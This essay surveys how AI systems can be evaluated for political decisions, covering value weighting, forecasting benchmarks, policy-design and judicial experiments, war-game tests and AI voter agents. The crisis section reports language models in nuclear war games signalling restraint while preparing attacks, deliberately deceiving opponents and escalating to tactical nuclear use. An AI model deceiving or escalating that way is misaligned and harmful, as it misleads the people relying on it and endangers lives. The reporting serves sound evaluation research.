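An assessor can make more progress by dividing a decision into parts. A minister setting housing benefit, for example, has to predict the effects of different levels, find options worth considering, weigh tenants' interests against taxpayers', apply the law, and choose before a deadline.

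Predictions can be checked against what happens, though only later. If a system gives a 70% chance that rent arrears will fall, one result cannot prove it wrong, but about 70 of every 100 forecasts it makes at that probability should come true. Policy forecasts are harder to check because they depend on what the government does. The system may predict arrears at five levels of benefit, but the minister picks one, and nobody sees what would have happened at the other four. The government can sometimes try different levels in different towns, but it cannot run a similar trial of going to war.

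Testers can only partly score how well a system finds policy options. Nobody has a complete list of possible policies, so they can't say for certain that a system missed the best one. But they can check whether its proposals are feasible and affordable, and whether it overlooked an option that would have been better for everybody.

The law provides a fairly good answer key in clear cases, such as whether a statute allows the minister to exclude students. In unclear cases lawyers disagree, and testers would have to treat the final court's ruling as correct. This can be unfair to a system that reasons well. A system that agreed with the two dissenting judges in the Diella case would get no marks, even if their argument was better.

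Decisions made under a deadline can also be scored only in part. Suppose benefit offices need the new benefit level by 1 December, but the latest rent figures come out on 10 December. Testers can record whether the system met the deadline and later work out how much the new figures would have changed its choice. But whether it should have waited depends on how bad a late payment is compared with a wrong one.

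Political decisions involve weighing values, and there is no agreed answer key for that. *Position* (2026) describes the same gap in tests of moral reasoning in AI. Researchers have well-established data on what people believe about morality, but nothing comparable on what different moral theories require. Each team therefore builds its own set of moral norms, which makes scores from different tests hard to compare. The paper recommends writing down how particular theories get from values to judgements. Testers could then check whether a system applies a given theory correctly, though not whether it is the right theory to apply.

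Testing each part separately could also miss how the parts affect one another. In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024), Innerarity distinguishes ends from means but warns against treating them as unconnected. A minister might build flats instead of increasing a benefit after learning that landlords would absorb most of the increase through higher rents. A system could forecast the rent rises accurately but fail to treat them as a reason to reconsider the benefit increase.

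### Three policies with known effects

Even perfect predictions of a policy's effects would not be enough to score a political decision as right or wrong. Suppose a town has three equally large groups of households and can adopt one of three policies. Everyone knows exactly how many euros a month each household would gain or lose under each policy.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total | Worst-off group |
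|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | +10 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| Y | +3 | +3 | +3 | 9 | +3 |
| Z | +30 | −2 | −8 | 20 | −8 |

Anyone who wants the largest total gain will choose Z, and anyone who wants to protect the worst-off group will choose Y, the only policy under which nobody loses. In a town vote, a majority would choose X over either alternative, because groups A and B prefer it to Y, and groups B and C prefer it to Z.

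These are all reasonable ways to choose, but they lead to three different policies. Their supporters agree on every fact in the table, so a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

A small change in values can also change the answer. Suppose an official adds up gains and losses but counts each euro lost as two euros, because losing money hurts more than gaining it helps. Z still comes first, with 10 points to Y's 9 and X's 8. If the official counts each euro lost as €2.20, Z falls to 8 points and Y wins with 9. Psychologists could measure how much people dislike losses, but someone would still have to decide whether public policy should weigh losses as heavily as people do.

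A new option can reduce the disagreement. The town could adopt Z, tax each household in group A €24 a month, and give €9 to each household in group B and €15 to each in group C. If the transfer costs nothing to run, the groups end up with +6, +7 and +7. Everyone does better than under Y, and the total is still 20. A tester could fairly mark down a system that recommended Y and missed this option. But a majority would still vote for X, because groups A and B would each get €10 from it.

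Suppose a company tests AI systems on this problem and awards marks in proportion to the total gain. A system that picks Z scores 100%, one that picks X scores 70%, and one that picks Y scores 45%. A government that read these scores as a ranking of competence could be mistaken, because the system that scored 45% may have understood the effects just as well as the others but given more weight to the poorest result.

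*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) ranks language models on how they distribute work in a simulated community, where raising productivity tends to increase inequality. It finds that most models favour productivity. Someone has to decide how much inequality a given gain in productivity can justify before anyone can call that preference a fault or combine productivity and equality into one score.

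As *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and that this is a fact about the values rather than a sign of human ignorance. The paper argues that anyone who builds a single scale for all values has to choose arbitrary weights, rank the values inconsistently from case to case, or leave some of them out.

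Berlin may have been too pessimistic. Governments compare very different things whenever they pass a budget, and some put a price on preventing a death when they decide which roads to make safer. But another government could reasonably choose a different price. Even if a correct scale exists, testers cannot use it until people agree on what it is.

### Who sets the weights?

Any overall score needs weights, and if nobody else sets them, the people who design the test will. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns that tests of how AI models ought to behave can build in the values of their designers, who often work in machine learning or at large technology firms. Those values may be good, but people in other professions or countries may not share them. The paper argues for tests that show how a model's values compare with those of different groups, so that disputed choices can be made through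 democratic debate instead of by engineers. Such a test could show that a system usually chooses as Danish social democrats would, but not whether those choices are right.

Developers could write principles instead of setting numerical weights. Constitutional AI, for example, uses a list of written principles to train a model. But *The Specification Trap* points out that someone still has to apply the principles to particular cases. The same list could include "protect the poorest" and "reward work", which would often lead to different levels of housing benefit.

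Decisions could also be scored by asking the public, but majority opinions can be inconsistent with one another, as an example in Estlund shows. A university committee of three has to decide whether to give an academic a permanent post, which requires excellence in both teaching and research. One member thinks she is excellent only at teaching, another only at research, and the third at both. A majority therefore considers her an excellent teacher, and a majority considers her an excellent researcher, but only one member would give her the post.

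This does not worry Estlund, because a committee needs to reach a decision rather than hold consistent opinions. But an answer key does need to be consistent. If testers built one from these votes, a system could agree with the key about her teaching and her research, draw the conclusion that follows, and be marked wrong.

An elected parliament could avoid the inconsistency by debating the weights and passing them as a set. Testers could then measure how faithfully a system follows them. This would suit a decision-maker within a mandate, since humans are supposed to choose its aims. It would not work for a ruler that chose its own values and that humans could not override, because a low score might mean only that the ruler disagreed with parliament.

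### A partial answer key

People who disagree about the best policy may still agree that there are some things no policy should do. A parliament could require that nobody is detained without a legal basis, that no family with children loses its home because of a benefit cut, and that spending stays within the approved budget. Testers could then give a system several hundred realistic cases and count how often it broke each rule.

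In the three-policy example, the town might decide that no group may lose more than €7 a month. This rules out Z but leaves X, Y and the version of Z with a tax. If the town lowers the limit to €5, X fails as well. Choosing the limit is a value judgement, but people can agree on a limit more easily than on a complete set of weights. Someone who wants the largest total and someone who wants to protect the poorest could both accept a limit of €7, even though they would then choose different policies.

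However, minimum standards have to allow for risk. A government can't guarantee that there will never be a famine, so the standard would have to specify how likely a famine may be and how much the government should spend to reduce that risk. The standards can also conflict. In a severe recession, a government may be unable to keep every family housed without exceeding its budget, and it can't determine from the standards alone which one to break.

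These tests also don't show how well a system decides once it has passed them. A cautious system could pass every test by leaving all existing policies as they are. Even avoiding disasters far more reliably than people do would not give a system a right to rule. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, nevertheless thinks that defenders of democracy need an answer to the possibility of such a system.

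An assessor could report several results instead of one score: how accurate the system's forecasts were, how many legal errors it made, which better options it missed and how often it broke a minimum standard. The report could also describe how the system tends to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, without scoring it.

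## How well do AI systems forecast, design policy and apply rules?

Researchers have tested forecasting more thoroughly than any other part of a political decision, largely because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. They usually ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 0.5 to every question.

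The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes, correctly, that each of a hundred events has an 80% chance of happening. Forecasting 80% for each will give an average score of about 0.16. Forecasting 100% will give a worse score, about 0.20, because each of the 20 or so events that don't happen will add a full point to the total before averaging.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

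The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its "dataset" questions come from databases that track things like share prices and armed conflicts. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often concern one-off events, for which nobody can look up how often something similar has happened.

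The gap in forecasting accuracy between language models and superforecasters has closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the difference at 0.017 and projected that it would disappear around November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

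The best of them came from a startup called Cassi AI. Its system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. It trailed the superforecasters, but if it were exactly as accurate as they are, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. It was the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

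Failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with an index score of 69.3. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

The human score also dates from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had little time for a large number of questions, and that AI systems have since answered different ones. These are fair points, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions and admits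 that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

AI systems may also be copying market prices. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market prices for some questions, the model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with them (0.994). *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 market questions the same total weight as 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. A government could sensibly copy a good market price, but there is no market for questions such as whether a new benefit rule will increase rent arrears in a particular town.

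A contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus in the spring of 2026 avoided most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions during the same period, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts and compared the two teams on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals still led by a large margin, but that was true only of the earlier contests.

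People did better in the individual results, where nine of the ten professionals had higher total scores than every bot. The bots came close as a team partly because combining their forecasts helped. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding dozens of weaker bots made the result worse. A ministry using AI forecasts would therefore do better to combine a few good systems than to pick one or use every system available.

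In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

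The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with professionals, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. It also rewards entrants for spending the most time close to the right answer, which favours a bot that can revise its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI firm, described recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

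Cost may matter more to a government than the exact ranking. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An official could then request forecasts for 50 versions of a policy instead of two. Some governments are already interested, and the startup Mantic has done work for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

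But the cup covered only four months, and a pension reform can take decades to show its full effects. Capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested over such periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year, possibly because they rely on past rates of change. Relying on the past is a problem for governments because they often want forecasts most when it is a poor guide.

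### Forecasting the effects of a policy

A minister deciding whether to raise housing benefit wants to know what the increase would change. An excellent forecaster of next year's events could still get that wrong. Suppose a government raised the benefit in five of the past ten years, mostly during recessions, when more tenants were already falling behind with their rent. Arrears could then be higher in the years with an increase, even if the increases reduced them.

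| Kind of year | Benefit raised: years | Average arrears | Benefit not raised: years | Average arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 4 | 12% | 1 | 14% |
| Normal | 1 | 5% | 4 | 7% |
| All years | 5 | 10.6% | 5 | 8.4% |

In both recession years and other years, arrears were two percentage points lower when the benefit went up. But most increases come in recessions, when arrears are higher, so a forecaster who knew only that the government was about to raise the benefit would be right to predict higher arrears. A minister might wrongly conclude from this forecast that increases cause arrears.

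*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found this problem in a test of models that predict shop sales. More data improved the models' forecasts, but it improved their estimates of the effect of a price change only when the shops had not been setting prices in response to demand. A model trained specifically for questions about cause and effect did no better than the ordinary forecasting models. The paper warns that ranking models by forecast accuracy alone can favour those worst at predicting the effect of a change. These were specialised statistical models rather than chatbots, but government records have the same defect as the shops' records, because ministers also act in response to events.

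There is less evidence on language models. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Experts whom the blog's author interviewed in 2026 expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional questions. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

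Researchers cannot rerun history with one thing changed to check a forecast, but they can rerun a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Language models read a report on the state of a game and predicted what would happen later. In some cases, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change and played on to compare the forecasts with what happened. The change was either to switch a civilisation's government to a republic or to give it 500 gold.

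All nine models the researchers examined closely made some use of the information about the change, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062. But their forecasts without any intervention were fairly poor. Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the best model did only slightly better than someone answering 50% every time, and the worst did much worse. The questions covered events up to 210 turns ahead, which is most of a typical game. Ten people answered 24 questions and also did little better than guessing, but that group is too small to show whether people or models forecast better. The computer opponents in Freeciv also don't adapt as people do. Landlords might respond to a higher benefit by raising rents, and a system that can predict the effect of a gift of gold in the game may still fail to predict that.

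The most encouraging results come from real policy trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to predict the results. She used only studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made predictions for 862 results from 21 papers.

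Half of Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. If the standard deviation of pupils' exam marks is 10, that is within about half a mark. But most policies in the sample had small effects, so even a crude guess would often be close. Vivalt therefore compared the model with two simple methods. Always predicting no effect gave an average squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, about 40% lower than the better of the two.

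The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the range, and forecasts with wider ranges usually had larger errors. An official could use these ranges to decide which policies need a trial and which forecasts to trust.

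However, no human experts answered the same questions, so we cannot tell from the study whether a finance ministry would do better with Astra than with its own economists. The questions may also have been easier than those in ordinary policy work. Of the 39 papers Vivalt initially selected, 37 used random assignment, and she chose those with detailed plans. A minister considering a national rent freeze has no registered trial to describe to the model, and a freeze could change how many flats landlords build, which a small trial would not reveal.

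Even with reliable estimates, officials would still have to decide how much risk to take. Vivalt calculated that if a decision-maker picked the most promising tenth of the results by the upper end of each forecast instead of its average, between 21% and 40% of the choices would change. Two people with the same forecasts may reasonably choose differently if one wants a chance of a large improvement and the other wants the best average result.

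### Designing a policy

Two experiments from 2022 had AI systems design a policy. Zheng and colleagues, then mostly at the software company Salesforce, described the better-known one in *The AI Economist*. In their simulated economy, artificial workers with different skills gathered and traded wood and stone, and built houses for money. Another AI system, the planner, set a tax rate for each income band and shared the revenue equally among the workers.

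The workers learned by trial and error how to earn money without working too much, while the planner learned which taxes gave the best results once the workers had adapted to them. This adaptation made the planner's task harder, because a tax that looks good at first may fail when people change their behaviour. For example, some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, and the planner had to set rates that still worked when they did so.

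The planner aimed for the highest product of equality and productivity. An earlier version of the work, published in 2020, reported a result 16% better than that of a well-known tax formula based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work. But when people played a simplified version of the game for money, the AI's tax schedule achieved only about the same trade-off as the formula, so the artificial workers were evidently not a very good guide to real ones. The researchers also chose to multiply equality by productivity, and combining the two differently would have led to different taxes.

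Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind let people vote instead of choosing a formula themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how to divide it. The researchers used data from human players to build simulated players, trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players, and tested that rule on new people.

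Payouts under the resulting rule depended on what share of their own money each player had contributed. A poor player who put in nearly everything could do well, while players who contributed less than about half of their money got almost nothing back. Most players preferred this rule to several standard alternatives, including equal shares and payouts in proportion to the amount each player contributed.

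This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people played under the rule and voted on it. But they voted on a game lasting a few minutes. A real electorate includes people who cannot work, and they might fare badly under a rule that rewards effort. A system trained to win votes could also learn to sacrifice a minority if that pleased everyone else. In the earlier three-policy example, its training would favor policy X, which leaves one group worse off.

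Later work has mostly extended these experiments, not applied them in government. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues had people draw on a shared pool of resources and decide how much to return. Their AI system learned to give generously when the pool was full and to give less, temporarily, to people who had returned little. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this behaviour and that players could understand, and it was more popular than the original. This suggests that an AI system can help design a policy without running it. Officials could study the system's behaviour, write it down as an ordinary rule and put it to parliament.

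*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) replaced the artificial workers with language models playing up to 100 people, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. Another language model proposed tax schedules, some of which produced higher welfare than Saez's approach by the study's own measure. The simulated workers can now state their preferences in words, but a model playing a nurse may respond to a tax increase the way nurses do in its training data, and nobody knows how often that matches what real nurses do.

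None of these studies compared an AI system's policy with one that experienced civil servants designed for the same problem. To test this fairly cheaply, a finance ministry and an AI system could each propose a benefit reform within the same budget, and a few towns could try each reform once their local councils approved it. For now, there is better evidence that AI can predict a policy's effects than that it can find a good policy.

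### Applying rules

Judges are a useful comparison for AI systems that apply rules, since researchers have already recorded how judges decide invented cases. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated one of these experiments with the language model GPT-4o. The case was an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point.

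GPT-4o, like the law students in the earlier experiment, responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. The professional judges did the opposite, and were more influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge by changing its instructions, but had little success.

Posner and Saran had results from only 31 federal judges, or about eight for each combination of the two details. They could have the model decide the case as many times as they liked, but a hundred decisions from one model are more like a hundred decisions from one judge than like one decision from each of a hundred judges.

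Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different case and a newer model, GPT-5. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Whether this makes GPT-5 a better judge depends partly on what judges are for. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* explains that legal scholars call the strict approach formalist and contrast it with a realist one, in which judges also respond to considerations such as fairness. A Washington Post column, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' departures from the law might show their fallibility, their wisdom, or both.

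Judges have good reasons to apply rules strictly. People can plan their lives more easily if they know how a court will apply the law, and two defendants who did the same thing should not get different results because one is more likeable. A judge who ignores a rule written by an elected parliament also replaces parliament's decision with a personal one.

Nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. Suppose a law stops housing benefit for anyone who is away from home for more than 13 weeks, and a tenant spends 14 weeks in hospital after a car accident. A sensible official would probably look for an exception. An AI system that stopped the payment would be following the rule correctly but might leave the tenant homeless.

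Posner and Saran's results cannot show which kind of departure the judges were making, but an experiment could. Researchers could give judges and AI systems some cases where following the rule produces a result that the rule's drafters clearly would not have wanted, and others that differ only in how likeable the person is. A participant with good judgement would depart from the rule, or at least report a problem, only in the first kind of case. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' departures look more like bias than wisdom, because a sympathetic portrait of the defendant should not affect whether the conviction was lawful.

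A different kind of legal test gave much worse results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The board's work is close to what Albania's government promised to give Diella. A committee of judges marked the answers. On average, the models got 72% of the facts right, but their legal reasoning was correct less than 40% of the time.

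The models' age cannot fully explain the difference, since the most advanced ones in the Polish study included GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. The difference in tasks probably mattered more. In the American experiments, a model received a prepared file and chose between two outcomes. The Polish exam also required it to write a judgment with the proper structure and reasons. Newer models might do considerably better on that exam, but a high score on choosing outcomes would not prove it.

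The Polish judges also noticed that the best answers looked like real judgments. Some might have seemed professionally written to someone without legal training. An official who approved such a draft because it read well could miss the faulty reasoning, and a losing bidder might need a lawyer to find it.

### Decisions in a crisis

Foreign policy crises combine most of the difficulties in the earlier tests. Leaders have to predict how a rival will respond and choose among options that nobody has fully listed, often before they have the information they want. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, helped produce one of the largest tests of AI systems in this area. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven language models with questions based on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation,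 intervention, alliances and cooperation between states.

Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A country that chose its AI adviser by price or speed could therefore end up with a more aggressive foreign policy without anyone deciding to adopt one.

This test measured preferences rather than correct answers, because experts disagree about when escalation is wise. A cautious recommendation may prevent a war or encourage an invasion. In the test, the models often recommended less escalation for Russia and China than for the United States and the United Kingdom. An assessor can treat this as a possible fault without knowing the right policy, because if two scenarios are identical except for the country's name, a different answer needs a reason, such as a real difference in military strength.

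The models in the CSIS study are now well out of date. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The available actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

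In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a serious concession, however badly it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also reasoned in some detail about what their opponents believed and sometimes deliberately deceived them.

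The 95% figure comes from games that put the models in severe crises between imaginary countries, with no real lives at stake, so it is not the chance that these models would start a nuclear war. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. No group of people played the same games, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the design.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), did compare language models with people. It had 214 national security experts play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on many of the broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their decisions changed significantly with details of the scenario. A difference from the experts does not by itself show who was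 right, because the experts have never had to manage a nuclear war either.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became much more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. A government that had tested it only in open-ended games could have concluded that it was a cautious adviser, and discovered its willingness to escalate only during a real ultimatum.

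## Can a system be shown to represent the people it decides for?

A government choosing between a cautious foreign policy adviser and an aggressive one would want to know which comes closer to what its citizens want. Similarly, an AI system for housing benefit could forecast arrears well and apply every rule correctly, yet favour taxpayers over tenants more than the public does. One proposed solution is for the system to learn what people want and act on it, as an elected representative should.

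An assessor has to decide what "represent" means before testing whether a system represents the people it decides for. Suppose a town lets a system decide whether to close the high street to cars. The assessor could check whether the system correctly predicted how each resident would vote. She could ask residents whether they endorse the plan it produced. Or she could check whether the plan treats groups such as shopkeepers and wheelchair users fairly. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Residents may endorse a plan that none of them would have proposed, and a system that predicts every vote correctly may still choose a plan that ruins the shopkeepers because most residents want it.

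### Predicting each person's choice

Some researchers want to give every citizen a software agent that votes on individual policies, so that nobody has to accept a party's whole programme to get the parts they like. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could do this. They used data from 267 volunteers who chose between pairs of proposals on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

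The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as their age, education, location and political leaning. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually beat the simpler rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

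All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Some predictions also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full use as voters' agents. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones have some of the same problems.

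The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all volunteers. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. A government could use such estimates to improve a small survey, but the total can be accurate even if the agent did not vote as each person would have.

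An agent that knows only a few facts about a person's background can predict only what similar people tend to choose. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that adding more personal information helped surprisingly little. They built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

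The researchers scored each of the twin's answers by how close it was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
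| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers barely changed accuracy. They helped the model distinguish between people, which the correlation measures, but 0.197 is still weak. Few of the questions concerned binding political decisions, so the result may not apply exactly to such decisions. Still, it suggests that a long interview with a citizen does not guarantee that an agent will represent them faithfully.

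How well language models match people's votes also depends on the type of vote. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had models imitate voters in American presidential elections and in Aarau, a Swiss city where residents voted on how to spend a public budget. The models matched people's choices 84.5% of the time in the American elections, but 5.7% of the time in the real Aarau vote, where there were many projects to compare.

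The models were also less consistent than residents across ballot formats. Residents' preferences were 97.1% consistent between ticking projects and giving them points, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini, the most accurate language model in the study. Most political decisions resemble Aarau's budget more than a choice between two famous candidates, so a high score on a presidential election is weak evidence that an agent could vote on a budget.

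An agent might not need to match every choice, though. According to Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *Habermolt*, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats an agent as representing a person if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person there. An agent that misjudged its owner's third choice would still pass if that choice never affected the result. But one person rarely changes the result of a large vote, so testers would have to replace many voters at once, since almost any agent would pass if they replaced one at a time.

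### How an average can hide a minority

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is deciding whether to keep a bus route. A majority group makes up 80% of the town and a minority group 20%. A system predicts everyone's vote and is right for 90% of the majority but only 40% of the minority.

| | People | Correct predictions | Actual votes to keep the route | Predicted votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
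| Majority group | 800 | 720 (90%) | 380 | 380 |
| Minority group | 200 | 80 (40%) | 180 | 60 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 560 | 440 |

The system is right 80% of the time overall, but less than half the time for the minority. The town would have voted 560 to 440 to keep the buses, but the system cancels them by the same margin.

The direction of the mistakes matters as well as their number. The system made 80 mistakes about the majority, but 40 were in each direction, so they cancelled out. All 120 of its mistakes about the minority were in the same direction. An assessor therefore needs to know, for each group, how often the system was right and how far its predicted vote share was from the real one.

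Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors of this kind in real data. They gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, short profiles of Americans who had reported in a survey how they voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in the 2020 data. Claude's overall estimate of the Democratic vote that year was only 3.1 percentage points off, but its estimate was 10.6 points too low for men and 3.5 points too high for women. Across the three elections, its estimate of the gap between men and women was about three times the actual gap.

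Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for over 99% of voters. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut its largest error for men or women by 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made Claude underestimate Black voters' support for the Democrats by 18.5 points, when its estimate had previously been within a point. So designers cannot make an agent fair simply by hiding every sensitive fact from it, and have to test the effect of each one.

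These predictions were also fairly easy. The study left out people who had not voted or had backed a smaller party, and the models' training data probably included a great deal about all three elections, which would not be true of a new local dispute.

### Writing a statement that people endorse

A system may not need to predict every vote if it can produce something that people accept when they see it. DeepMind's Democratic AI did this with a rule for sharing money in a game. Another team, mostly at the same company, tried it with political opinions, and named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who argue rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with a group of about five people:

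1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
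6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, the researchers set up 75 groups of six, chose one person in each to act as mediator, and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

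That is a fairly small lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's speed is a bigger advantage, since it took seconds to do what took people several minutes. Tessler and colleagues also consider speed more important than any superhuman skill at mediation.

Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when other participants only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the method may explain more of the effect than the use of AI does.

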